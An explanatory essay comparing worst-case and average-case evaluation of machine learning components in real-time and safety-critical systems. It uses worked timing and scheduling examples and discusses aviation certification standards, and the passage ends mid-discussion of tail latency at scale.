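# Worst-Case and Average-Case Evaluation of Real-Time and Safety-Critical Machine Learning Systems

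## Time, error, and the difference between a mean, a percentile and a maximum

An average-case evaluation measures how a system behaves over the mix of inputs it receives in ordinary use. In a worst-case evaluation, the engineer looks for a limit that the system will not cross on any input it may receive. Builders of flight controls and braking systems have traditionally wanted such a limit, while operators of large online services mostly watch averages. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that machine learning developers usually evaluate a model by its expected loss, which is an average, and that this is not enough for medical decision support or autonomous driving.

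A learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, can fail by producing a wrong result or a late one. For example, a detector, a neural network that finds the positions of pedestrians in a camera image, may return wrong positions, or return the right ones too late for the car to brake. *Real-Time Computing* (Shin and Ramanathan, 1994) counts both as failures of correctness, because a result in a real-time system has to be right and arrive in time. It gives the example of antilock braking, where a program reads the brake pedal and the wheel speeds, works out whether a wheel has locked, and moves the valves. If the program reaches the correct conclusion too late, the car may already be spinning. The time by which a computation must deliver its result is its deadline.

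### Three summaries of one loss

The same notation works for both time and error. Let $x$ be a single case, consisting of the input and, when measuring time, the state of the hardware when the input arrives. The hardware state matters because the same instruction can take far longer if the processor has to fetch its data from slow memory. Let $L(x)$ be the loss in that case, where a larger number is worse. For time, $L(x)$ can be the running time in milliseconds. For error, it might be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or the distance in metres between a pedestrian and the detector's estimate of their position.

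The mean weighs every case by how often it occurs:

$$\text{mean} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(x)]$$

Here $D$ is the input distribution, the relative frequency with which different inputs occur in use. The percentile is the smallest limit $u$ that a share $p$ of cases stays within:

$$q_p = \min\{\,u : \Pr_{x \sim D}[L(x) \le u] \ge p\,\}$$

With $p = 0.99$ this is the 99th percentile. When the loss is a response time, operators call a high percentile the tail latency. The maximum is the largest loss on any allowed input:

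$$\text{maximum} = \max_{x \in S} L(x)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed inputs, and the formula contains no frequencies. An input in $S$ counts in full even if it has never occurred.

The mean and the percentile both depend on a distribution over inputs, while the maximum depends only on the set of inputs, $S$. When a car moves from a motorway to a city centre, the mix of inputs shifts, and the mean can change even if the program doesn't. The maximum stays the same as long as $S$ already covered both places, but someone has to specify $S$.

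*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) shows how a percentile depends on a probability distribution. The paper considers small disturbances of an input, such as slight changes to the pixels of an image, and defines the worst loss as the maximum over a permitted set of disturbances. It then relaxes this maximum to the smallest bound that the loss exceeds on no more than a share ρ of the disturbances. This relaxed bound is a percentile, and defining it requires a probability distribution over the disturbances, which the maximum does not need. The percentile can never be above the maximum, but it can be far below it, because it leaves out the worst disturbances, however bad they are, if they are rare enough.

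### A detector with a 33 ms deadline

Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second, one about every 33 ms, and the detector must finish each frame within that time. It takes 10 ms on 99% of frames and 60 ms on the remaining 1%. The mean is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 60 = 10.5 ms, less than a third of the deadline. But 1% of 30 frames a second is 0.3 slow frames a second, so the detector misses a deadline about every 3.3 seconds.

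| Summary of running time | Value | Within 33 ms? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5 ms | yes |
| 99th percentile | 10 ms | yes |
| 99.9th percentile | 60 ms | no |
| Maximum | 60 ms | no |

The 99th percentile is no better than the mean at revealing the slow frames here. Exactly 99% of frames finish in 10 ms, so the 99th percentile is 10 ms, and the slow frames are all in the remaining 1%. A percentile can reveal a problem only if the problem is more common than the share of frames the percentile leaves out, and someone has to choose that share.

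None of these figures shows when the slow frames occur. An hour of driving contains 108,000 frames, of which about 1,080 are slow. These could be scattered evenly or, if a dense crowd slows the detector down, say, they could fill 36 consecutive seconds of video. The mean, percentiles and maximum of the frame times would be the same in both cases. A single slow frame can also make the next one late, so the number of slow frames can understate the number of missed deadlines. If the detector processes frames in order and never abandons one, the frame after a slow one finishes about 70 ms after the slow one arrived, but its deadline was at about 67 ms.

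The two values are invented, but real running times do vary. *Robust DNN Partitioning and Resource Allocation Under Uncertain Inference Time* (2025) cites measurements of image-recognition networks on several generations of iPhone chips. The running times varied widely and included many outliers. On one of the chips, the A11, they roughly followed a bell curve.

The same distinction applies to error. Accuracy is a mean. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, then 99% accuracy is a mean loss of 0.01. This figure doesn't show which 1% of inputs fail. They might be blurred images with nobody near the road, or they might include every pedestrian in a wheelchair. *LOCUS* (2026) points out that accuracy and related metrics average over the inputs seen in deployment, while people often judge a deployed system one decision at a time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment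 Research* (2026) goes further and argues that where a few very large losses dominate, the mean does not summarise the quantity of interest at all.

The percentile and the maximum also provide little information when answers are counted only as right or wrong. At 99% accuracy, the 99th percentile of the loss is 0 and the maximum is 1. The maximum then shows only whether any allowed input gets a wrong answer, and for a neural network of useful size and a broad set of inputs, at least one nearly always does. Measuring the error in metres makes the maximum more informative. An engineer may be able to accept a detector that misplaces a pedestrian by up to 20 centimetres, but not one that is sometimes off by five metres.

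### Hard deadlines, soft deadlines and danger

How much a late frame matters depends on what the detector is for. A missed deadline counts as a failure in a hard real-time system, while a late result only loses value in a soft one. The detector above could use the same network in a soft system that draws boxes on a home video and in a hard system where its output triggers the brakes.

Deadlines come from the application, often from the top down. In Shin and Ramanathan's air-defence example, the system must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. To do that, it must identify the missile within 0.2 seconds, and the subtasks of identification have tighter deadlines still. Their definitions differ slightly from the ones just given. They call a deadline hard if missing it can be catastrophic, and they add a middle class, firm, for results that are useless once late but whose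 lateness does little harm. Many engineers use "hard" more broadly, for any deadline whose miss the designers count as a failure. The broader use has the advantage of separating whether a result is late from whether its lateness is dangerous.

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, lists loss of life, significant property damage and harm to the environment. A real-time system need not be safety-critical, though people tend to confuse the two because many systems, such as antilock brakes, are both. An inkjet printer, for example, has a hard deadline because the ink must leave the nozzle while the print head is over the right spot, but missing that deadline spoils the page without hurting anyone.

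A cancer hospital in Panama used a planning program to calculate how long to irradiate each patient. The program accepted at most four shielding blocks, which protect healthy tissue from the beam. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that in August 2000, staff who needed a fifth block found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one. The program accepted the data without a warning, and for at least one way of entering the blocks, it returned a treatment time about twice as long as it should have been. The hospital used the new method on 28 patients. By the time investigators visited in May 2001, eight had died, and radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths.

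The program's output was a length of time, but safety did not depend on how fast the program produced it, and even ten minutes per plan would have been safe. People died because the output was wrong. An average would hide this kind of error well, because the fault appeared only when staff entered the blocks in a particular way. The investigators describe no such fault in plans entered as the manual prescribed.

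### Worst-case execution time, safe bounds and pessimism

A program's maximum running time is called its worst-case execution time, or WCET. It is the longest time the program can take on given hardware, over all inputs and hardware states. Engineers almost never know the exact WCET of a real program, because there are too many combinations to try. They can sometimes calculate a safe bound, which the true WCET never exceeds but which may be well above it. According to *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom et al., 2008), the standard survey of the field, such a bound must never underestimate the WCET and should overestimate it as little as possible.

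The gap between a safe bound and the true worst case is the pessimism of the bound. If an analysis of the detector gave a bound of 75 ms, its pessimism would be 15 ms, since the true worst case is 60 ms. Outside invented examples, the gap is usually unknown because measuring it would require the true WCET, as Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Worst-case performance for real-time systems*. It can be very large. They calculated bounds for a set of benchmark programs on Patmos, a processor designed to have predictable timing, and compared them with actual runs. One program, an implementation of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, finished in about 0.3% of its bound. They tried to slow it down with other inputs, but none doubled its running time. The analysis had to allow for a waiting list of up to 1,000 nodes, although the list stays short in practice.

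Pessimism changes which hardware an engineer prefers. Schoeberl and colleagues compare hypothetical processors running the same program. Processor A has the lowest average time, but it is so complicated that analysis yields only a high bound. Processor B is slower than A both on average and in its true worst case, but its bound is lower. B is the better choice for a hard real-time system because the bound is the only figure the engineer can promise. Low pessimism alone does not make a processor a good choice, since processor D has a bound very close to its true worst case, but both are higher than on any of the others.

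*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes a neural network that steers a small model racing car and must produce a command every 100 ms. With fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, the analysis guarantees that the network finishes within 82.83 ms. The network therefore meets its deadline, whatever its true WCET and however pessimistic the bound. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the timing analysis becomes inaccurate and the guarantee is lost. The car might still meet every deadline, but the analysis can't show whether it does. The same is true when the bound is above the deadline.

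### What it takes to verify each one

To verify a mean, a developer has to estimate it from a sample, because nobody has the full distribution $D$. As Robey and colleagues describe, the developer draws $N$ cases from $D$ and averages their losses. For the detector above, 10,000 frames drawn independently from $D$ would nearly always give a mean within about 0.1 ms of 10.5 ms. The estimate holds only for the distribution the frames came from.

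A percentile also comes from a sample, but most of the sample contributes little to it. The 99.9th percentile of 10,000 frames depends mainly on the slowest ten or so. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a procedure for approving AI agents for business use, warns about the same weakness in a related measure, the average loss among the worst 1% of outcomes. It therefore reports the number of observations used to calculate that average and a confidence bound.

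A maximum must hold in every case, so one frame that takes 61 ms refutes a claimed maximum of 60 ms, but no number of faster frames can prove it. Suppose the detector also takes 200 ms on one frame in a million. A test on 10,000 frames has a 99% chance of containing no such frame, and these slow frames raise the mean by only about 0.0002 ms. A camera running continuously at 30 frames a second would produce one about every nine hours.

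The largest value observed in a test is therefore distinct from the maximum, although the two often share a name. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the mean cost, the share of steps that violate a constraint, the largest violation at any step of a run, and a percentile of latency as separate measures for a learned controller. For running times, Wilhelm and colleagues warn that the longest measured time will generally fall short of the WCET, and that only methods that bound it from above, by analysing the program and a model of the hardware, can support a guarantee. They also report that measurement was the common method in most parts of industry. Shin and Ramanathan had already noted in 1994 that designers assume a worst-case value, often from testing or simulation, and that the real system exceeds it on rare occasions. One remedy they cite is a monitor that records each such event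 during operation so that designers can correct the assumed value.

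## The case for worst-case bounds

Engineers of brakes and flight controls ask for worst-case bounds because a late or wrong command can cause harm that later commands cannot undo. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who worked for the car-parts maker DENSO, wrote that worst-case performance is more important than average performance in a safety-critical system, and that developers are strictly accountable for what they build. Their claim concerns systems where a single outcome can be grave, not services that answer millions of mostly harmless requests.

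In a mean, good results can offset bad ones. The detector from the previous section takes 10 ms on 99% of frames and 60 ms on the rest, against a deadline of 33 ms. Suppose an update cuts the usual time to 8 ms but raises the slow one to 200 ms. The mean improves from 10.5 ms to about 9.9 ms, but the 2 ms saved on each ordinary frame has no benefit, since those frames already met the deadline. Meanwhile, a car at 50 km/h now travels 2.8 metres during a slow frame, up from 0.8 metres.

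Rare conditions also tend to be dangerous. Kuwajima and colleagues give a sample specification for a driving system in which fine days make up 40% of the test data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians on rainy nights and 99% otherwise, it finds about 97% overall. But on rainy nights people see least and wet roads lengthen braking distances. The specification therefore sets a separate performance requirement for each condition. This helps, but each requirement still applies to an average over all the test data for its condition.

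A bound also needs no assumption about how often inputs occur. Developers usually split one pool of data into training and test sets, so the two resemble each other. But as Kuwajima and colleagues point out, nobody knows how closely either resembles the data the system will meet in operation, and those data change over time. A bound requires only that inputs stay inside the allowed set $S$. When $S$ is a set of sensor ranges, a system can check this for each input as it arrives, whereas it cannot detect a shift in frequencies from any single input. Defining $S$ is much harder for camera images, because numerical ranges for the pixels do little to specify which scenes a car may meet.

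### Why a schedule needs maxima

The processor in a car usually runs more than one program. Suppose the detector shares a processor with a planner, which chooses a path, and a controller, which sets the steering and brakes. Each task starts at a fixed interval, called its period, and must finish before its next start. A scheduler selects which task runs at any moment. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, it runs the task with the nearest deadline, interrupting others if necessary.

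For $n$ independent tasks of this kind, the scheduler can guarantee every deadline exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C_i}{T_i} \le 1$$

where $C_i$ is the longest execution time of task $i$ and $T_i$ is its period. The fraction $C_i/T_i$ is the task's utilisation, the share of the processor it can demand. If the shares add up to more than 1, the tasks can demand more processor time than there is, and no other way of scheduling them would help.

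The detector in this example is a faster one, whose longest time of 18 ms is well within its deadline. Times are in milliseconds.

| Task | Mean time | Worst time | Period | Mean utilisation | Worst-case utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 10 | 18 | 33 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Planner | 8 | 20 | 50 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Controller | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sum | | | | 0.56 | 1.15 |

The three tasks are not guaranteed to meet their deadlines when they run together, even though the processor is idle 44% of the time on average and each task would meet its deadlines easily alone. Suppose all three start together and take their longest times. In the first 66 ms, the detector must finish two frames (36 ms), the planner one plan (20 ms) and the controller six commands (12 ms), for a total of 68 ms of work. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the detector finishes the second frame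 2 ms late.

An overload like this requires the detector and the planner to be slow together. If only one of them is slow, the sum stays below 0.91 even with the controller at its worst. Slow runs of both at once would be very rare if they were independent, but the mean times can't be used to check this. They may well be dependent, because a crowded junction can give the detector more objects to process and the planner more paths to compare. Both may therefore slow down just when the car most needs them.

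The car may still never miss a deadline, since the 18 ms and 20 ms bounds could be pessimistic, but the engineer can no longer guarantee it. The engineer can regain the guarantee by, for example, running the planner every 80 ms instead of every 50 ms. The planner's worst-case share then drops to 0.25, and the sum comes to just under 1. The drawback is that mean utilisation is then 0.50, so half of the processor's time goes unused on average.

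The simple sum also works only if each deadline is as long as the period. If the detector had to finish within 20 ms of each frame, the repaired schedule would still pass the test, but the detector's 18 ms and two runs of the controller would add up to 22 ms of work due within 20 ms. In such cases engineers add up the work due by each deadline, again using the longest times. Many industrial systems give tasks fixed priorities instead. The load is still a sum of worst-case shares, but a general guarantee then covers only loads up to about 69%.

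### The proof obligation

Someone who takes this position has to show that

$$\forall x \in S,\ \forall h \in H:\quad R(x,h) \le D \ \text{ and } \ E(x) \le e$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed inputs and $H$ the set of possible hardware states. $R$ is the time from the arrival of the input to the result, including any wait for other tasks, and $D$ is the deadline. $E$ is the error of the output and $e$ is the largest acceptable error.

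The hardware states include the effects of other programs on the processor and its memory, so a test on an otherwise idle machine covers few of them. *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, in the trade magazine Embedded Computing Design, warns that certification tests focused on accuracy typically leave out timing under real-world load and can miss a correct output that arrives late. Engineers who want a bound for all of $H$ usually use static timing analysis, which calculates the bound from the program and a model of the hardware.

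The limit on error raises a different difficulty, because $E(x)$ is undefined until someone specifies the correct output. Engineers write a specification for conventional software, but they often have only examples for a learned component. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the consequences for aircraft, where certification assumes that engineers can trace every behaviour to a written requirement. The usual check on whether tests have exercised a whole program also stops working. Every input activates all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

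### What the rules require

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels by the harm its failure could do, with level A for catastrophic failures and level D for minor ones. For levels A to C, the developer must verify that the source code is accurate and consistent, which includes checking worst-case execution timing. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires an upper estimate of the resources the software needs, including execution time. Both standards let the developer choose the method, so an assessor may accept a measurement-based estimate with an added margin, even though it is not a safe bound.

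The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing a standard for learned components in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the US regulator, gave an earlier target of June and reported about 1,800 ballot comments to deal with. The first issue will cover only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, that stop learning before they enter service, and it will go no higher than level C. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

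According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft leaves the implementation of a trained model to DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, without changing either. A network's execution time therefore appears to fall under the same rules as any other program's. The new material on implementation concerns whether the network still performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did in training. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) calculated how much the deployed model may differ from the trained one. If the limit on error is 20 cm and the trained model is at most 15 cm off on the test data, the deployed model may differ from it by up to 5 cm, since in the worst case the errors add. They derive similar margins for the mean error. Both calculations use a finite test set, so the "maximum" is only the largest error observed.

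Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have applied the draft to a working network. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, estimate a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, over 25 time steps. They assume level C. They set a maximum execution time, requiring the network to finish in less than 1 ms. Some of their numerical requirements are also maxima. For every input in the permitted range, a change by the smallest step the computer can represent must move the output by less than a thousandth of its range, and no intermediate value may leave its specified range. To keep intermediate values within range, they replaced functions in the network whose output can grow without limit with ones that clip it. A separate check marks the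 output as invalid when the inputs lie outside the permitted domain.

They require the mean error on the test data to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. The test set must also be large enough that, with at least 99% probability, the mean error over the whole domain is within 5% of the measured figure, and so no more than 3.15%. They explain that they can specify only statistics, not the right output for a particular input, because no known formula gives the weight from the flight parameters. For a helicopter with a maximum weight of 10 tonnes, the limit on mean error alone would allow estimates that are 200 kg off on 95 flights in 100 and two tonnes off on the other five. They also require the estimates to explain more than 80% of the variation in weight, which makes large errors less likely but sets no maximum.

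EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The consultation ran for three months, and the proposal is the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency said the framework would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and would bar safety-related systems from learning in service.

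EASA's earlier guidance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on generalisation. In learning theory, such a bound normally limits the average error on new data from the same distribution, so it would not satisfy the obligation above. The guidance also asks for evidence that small changes to an input do not disrupt the output. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to operations with no person present, and took comments until August. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has listed properties that applicants should turn into requirements, including how sensitive the output is to changes in the input and the "expected error", a statistical measure.

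The rules, then, largely agree with the worst-case engineers about timing. They accept averages for errors, but only in functions whose failure would be neither catastrophic nor hazardous. The committee has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B, and EASA has said that it will not accept learned components at those levels at first. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute EASA's caution to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Either could change without anyone proving a bound on error, so it would be a stretch to read these positions as a ruling that only bounds are acceptable.

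### Control loops that tolerate late results

Control engineers have a good objection to treating every deadline as absolute. If a controller runs every 10 ms and one run is late, the brakes and steering can keep the previous command until the next run, which starts from fresh measurements. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, point out that a late result may matter far less during steady driving than during an emergency manoeuvre. They also argue that caches and other features of modern processors give execution times a long tail, which makes the true worst case hard to find and so rare that designing for it is overly pessimistic. In their view, engineers should calculate how overruns affect the vehicle's movement instead of counting each one as a failure.

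Xu and colleagues use weakly hard constraints to describe which deadline misses are permitted. One kind requires that at least $m$ of every $k$ consecutive runs meet their deadlines. Another limits the number of consecutive misses. The designer also chooses what happens after a miss. The actuator can hold the last command or receive a zero, and the scheduler can let the late run finish and skip the next one, or stop it at once. With these rules and a mathematical model of the vehicle, they can analyze how far the vehicle may stray from the path it would follow with no misses. They call the design safe if that distance stays below a set limit, such as one that keeps a car in its lane.

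Practitioners also seem to tolerate some missed deadlines. In *A comprehensive survey of industry practice in real-time systems*, Akesson, Nasri and colleagues (2021) questioned 120 people who build embedded real-time systems, meaning computers inside products such as cars and aircraft, and 97 of them completed the survey. Three quarters of the systems had some safety-critical part. Only 15% of respondents said that the most time-critical functions must never miss a deadline. Another 45% said that some misses were tolerable, and 20% of all respondents would accept more than one in a hundred. On a separate question, 24 of the 57 who gave a definite answer said that their systems could survive two or more misses in a row.

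The same respondents reported hard deadlines much more often than that 15% would suggest. The survey defined a hard constraint as one whose violation counts as a system failure, and 79% of respondents in avionics, 56% in the car industry and 27% in consumer electronics said their system had one. Perhaps the answers differ because many engineers call a deadline hard when they design for it strictly, even if they know the product would survive a miss. The survey also found that 35% of respondents did not know how often their most critical functions could be late.

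Akesson and colleagues found that 67% of respondents estimated worst-case execution times from measurements, 34% used static analysis, and about 24% used both. The most common way to check deadlines was to run tests and look for overruns, which 61% did. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and those of other academics, and caution that the results hold only for practitioners with links to real-time research. These practitioners are probably more familiar than most with formal timing methods, so the rest of the industry may well use static analysis even less.

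### A limit on misses is still a maximum

Weakly hard constraints weaken the demand for a bound on each run, but they don't support the use of averages. A controller with a 10 ms period runs 360,000 times an hour. An average of 90% on time allows 36,000 late runs, and these could fall in one unbroken stretch of six minutes. A constraint that at least nine of every ten consecutive runs be on time allows about as many late runs in total, but never two of them within the same ten. Written out, it limits a maximum over all windows:

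$$\max_{j} \sum_{i=j}^{j+k-1} \text{miss}_i \le k - m$$

where $\text{miss}_i$ is 1 if run $i$ is late and 0 otherwise. A single bad window breaks the constraint, however good the rest of the drive was.

Proving that a system satisfies such a constraint also requires worst-case times, because mean times are not enough. Suppose the car in the scheduling example can cope as long as at least one of any two consecutive frames produces a result on time. The scheduler may then drop every second frame, so the detector needs at most 18 ms in every 66 ms, and the worst-case sum falls from 1.15 to 0.87. Since a processed frame still has a deadline of 33 ms, the engineer also has to add up the work due by each deadline. The margin is smallest at 50 ms, when 48 ms of work is due, so the guarantee holds and the planner can keep its 50 ms period. Dropping only every third frame would reduce the sum to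 0.96, but this would not be enough, because two processed frames in a row would again make 68 ms of work due in 66 ms.

Xu and colleagues also propose a worst-case bound as their safety measure, in this case on the distance between the vehicle and its ideal path. They apply the bound to the whole vehicle rather than to a single run, which is probably better for a feedback loop, since the vehicle's path determines whether anyone gets hurt. However, the engineer needs a trustworthy model of how the vehicle responds, and the analysis covers only a limited stretch of time. The measure is also of little use for a command that is issued once, such as the one that fires an airbag, because no later run can correct an error.

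The survey shows what engineers do and believe, but not whether their systems are safe. Only 7% of respondents said their system never misses a deadline, although 15% said it must never miss one. Of the respondents whose systems had safety-critical parts, 36% said the system reboots after a miss, compared with 8% of the others. Rebooting is a sensible precaution only if the vehicle can do without the system for as long as a reboot can take. The engineer therefore has to know the longest reboot time, because an average doesn't show how long the slowest reboots take.

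## The case for judging by average behaviour

A photo service that runs the detector from the earlier examples on its users' pictures has no deadline. Nobody notices if a picture takes 60 ms instead of 10, and if the network misses someone in the background, the user can add the tag by hand. The operator cares about the total cost, which is the number of pictures multiplied by the mean cost per picture.

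At this scale the mean is also very predictable. If the uses are independent and a single loss has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (its typical distance from the mean), then the average over $N$ uses has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The detector takes 10 ms on 99% of pictures and 60 ms on the rest, so $\sigma$ is about 5 ms. Over a million pictures, the average time will nearly always be within about 0.01 ms of 10.5 ms, so the whole job will take 2 hours 55 minutes of processor time, give or take about ten seconds. An operator who reserved 60 ms for every picture would set aside almost 17 hours and leave more than 80% of that time unused.

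The square-root rate depends on the measurements being independent. If an overloaded disk slows down thousands of pictures at once, those pictures count as little more than one independent measurement, and the average converges much more slowly.

Machine learning developers already judge most models by their average loss. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, give an example where the worst case can't rank the options. If a program has to guess a number that follows a bell curve, every guess has an infinite worst-case squared error because the curve has no end on either side. Minimising the mean squared error still gives the centre of the curve as the best guess. Real sensors have limited ranges, so engineers rarely meet this exact problem, but the worst case may then depend mostly on where someone set the limit. Holland and Tanabe are not defending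 the mean, though, and they also list cases where it misleads.

### Severity and uncertainty

The photo service is an easy case. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) offers a way to identify similar systems by dividing applications into two types. In Type A applications, predictions support decisions that can profoundly affect someone's life, such as a medical diagnosis, a loan approval or a prison sentence. Type B applications have low stakes and operate at large scale, such as choosing how strongly to compress the next few seconds of a streaming video or which story to put at the top of a web portal.

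Varshney separates the types by two criteria, the severity of unwanted outcomes and uncertainty about the data distribution. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, and a few seconds of grainy video doesn't reach it. A web portal can reduce its uncertainty by training on billions of data points, showing two versions of a page to different visitors and comparing the results over millions of clicks, whereas the developer of a diagnostic tool often doesn't know whether the training data resemble the patients it will be used on.

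Type A systems may also make only a few predictions, in which case the mean is a poor guide even if it is known exactly. If a tool errs on 5% of patients and a clinic uses it on 20, the clinic should expect one error, but it has a 7.5% chance of three or more. Over 20 million uses, the error rate would almost certainly be within about 0.01 percentage points of 5%. Varshney concludes that the maximum test error matters more than the average when there are only a few patients.

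Varshney notes that the two criteria need not agree, but finds that they usually do. A large bank can be an exception. It may decide millions of loan applications and know its applicants well, which makes the mean easy to estimate. But each wrong refusal can do real harm, and it is doubtful whether a good result for most applicants makes up for a bad one for the rest. A start-up's film recommender is another exception. Its errors do little harm, so the mean is the right thing to measure, but it is difficult to estimate because there is hardly any data. Driverless cars are also heavily used, but their worst errors are both grave and too rare to measure easily.

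The type depends on how the model is used, not on the model itself. Varshney counts speech transcription as Type B, which is right for subtitles but not for a doctor dictating a dose. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) use three groups instead: physical systems such as surgical robots, decisions about people, and data products such as advertising, media recommendations and spam filters. They argue that errors in data products are not typically safety hazards because they cause no immediate, severe harm to people. This is easier to accept for spam filters than for recommendations, where any harm could build up over many small choices and average clicks wouldn't measure it.

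### Quicksort and early exits

Computer scientists have long used averages to choose between algorithms. Quicksort, a widely used sorting method, picks one item as a pivot, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and then sorts both parts in the same way. Sorting a million items this way takes about 25 million comparisons, averaged over all possible orderings. But if every pivot is the smallest or largest item left, each pass removes only one item, and the total is about 500 billion. Merge sort takes at most about 20 million. Programmers often choose quicksort because it needs little extra memory and its steps run fast on real hardware, even though a comparison of worst cases alone would rule it out.

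The figure of 25 million assumes that all orderings are equally likely, but in practice they aren't. If the program always takes the first item as its pivot, a list that is already sorted triggers the worst case, and sorted lists are common. The usual remedy is to choose each pivot at random. The average then holds for every list, because it is taken over the program's random choices. Learned components have no such remedy for their errors. A detector's average error rate depends on the conditions in which it is used, such as how often it rains at night, and random choices inside the detector can't change those conditions.

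Designers of neural networks also accept a longer maximum running time to shorten the mean. One way is to add an early exit, an extra output partway through the network that returns an answer if the intermediate result is already clear enough. Suppose a network takes 10 ms for every input, and the designer adds a 1 ms exit test after the first 4 ms of layers. If 80% of inputs pass the test and the rest go through the remaining 6 ms of layers, the mean falls to 6.2 ms and the maximum rises to 11 ms.

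| Computing time | Without the exit | With the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs (80%) | 10 ms | 5 ms |
| Other inputs (20%) | 10 ms | 11 ms |
| Mean | 10 ms | 6.2 ms |
| 99th percentile | 10 ms | 11 ms |
| Maximum | 10 ms | 11 ms |

If a share $p$ of inputs passes, the mean is $11 - 6p$ ms, so the exit lowers it when more than one input in six passes. The maximum rises from 10 to 11 ms regardless of $p$. With a deadline of 10.5 ms, the original network is always on time, but the network with the exit is late on the one input in five that does not pass.

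On a busy server, though, the lower mean can also shorten the slow responses. Say 90 requests a second arrive at random moments at a single processor. The original network keeps the processor busy 90% of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 45 ms. With the exit, the processor is busy 56% of the time and the average wait is 4.5 ms. The mean response time falls from 55 ms to about 11 ms. The 99th percentile falls too, because waiting made up most of it. A camera that sends frames at a steady rate to its own processor doesn't get this benefit, because it has no queue to shorten.

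Some inputs that pass the test will get a wrong answer where the full network would have given the right one, so the operator also has to check whether saving 3.8 ms per input justifies those errors.

### What the operator has to show

The claim to verify is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(x)] \le c$$

where $D$ is again the input distribution and $c$ is the largest acceptable mean loss. $D$ here has to be the distribution the system meets now, and not the one its developers collected last year. The operator therefore needs a representative sample, a confidence interval and continued monitoring for drift, which is change in the distribution over time.

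A service with heavy use can draw its sample at random from live requests. The logs already record running times, but measuring errors takes more work because someone has to determine the right answer for each sampled request. A sample is also less informative when its requests are related. If 10,000 requests come from 100 users, with 100 from each, and errors for the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the sample estimates the average error rate only about as precisely as 917 independent requests would.

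The confidence interval gives the range of means compatible with the sample. For accuracy, the usual 95% interval extends on each side of the measured value by a margin of

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of independent cases. Solving for $n$ gives the sample size:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

If the operator expects an accuracy of about 90% and wants a margin of one percentage point, then $n = 3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0001$, or about 3,460 cases. An operator with no idea of the accuracy should assume 50%, the value that needs the largest sample, and label 9,604 cases. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a margin of a tenth of a point at 90% accuracy takes about 346,000 cases, 100 times as many as a margin of one point. A photo service receives that many pictures quickly, but its operator may not want to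 pay people to check them all.

Drift in running time is easy to detect. If harder inputs reduce the share that passes the exit test from 80% to 70%, the mean running time rises from 6.2 to 6.8 ms. The average over 1,000 requests normally varies by less than 0.1 ms, so at 90 requests a second the change would be clear within about 11 seconds. But a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89% takes thousands of newly labelled cases to confirm, and users get the extra wrong answers in the meantime. The operator can accept this delay only because each wrong answer does little harm.

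### When heavy use makes rare events common

A serious objection to averages comes from the operators of large services themselves. The more a system runs, the more often its rare failures occur, and some designs multiply them. Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, consider a server that typically replies in 10 ms but takes a second or more on one request in 100. If a user's request needs replies from 100 such servers, it is as slow as the slowest of them, and the share of slow requests is

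$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

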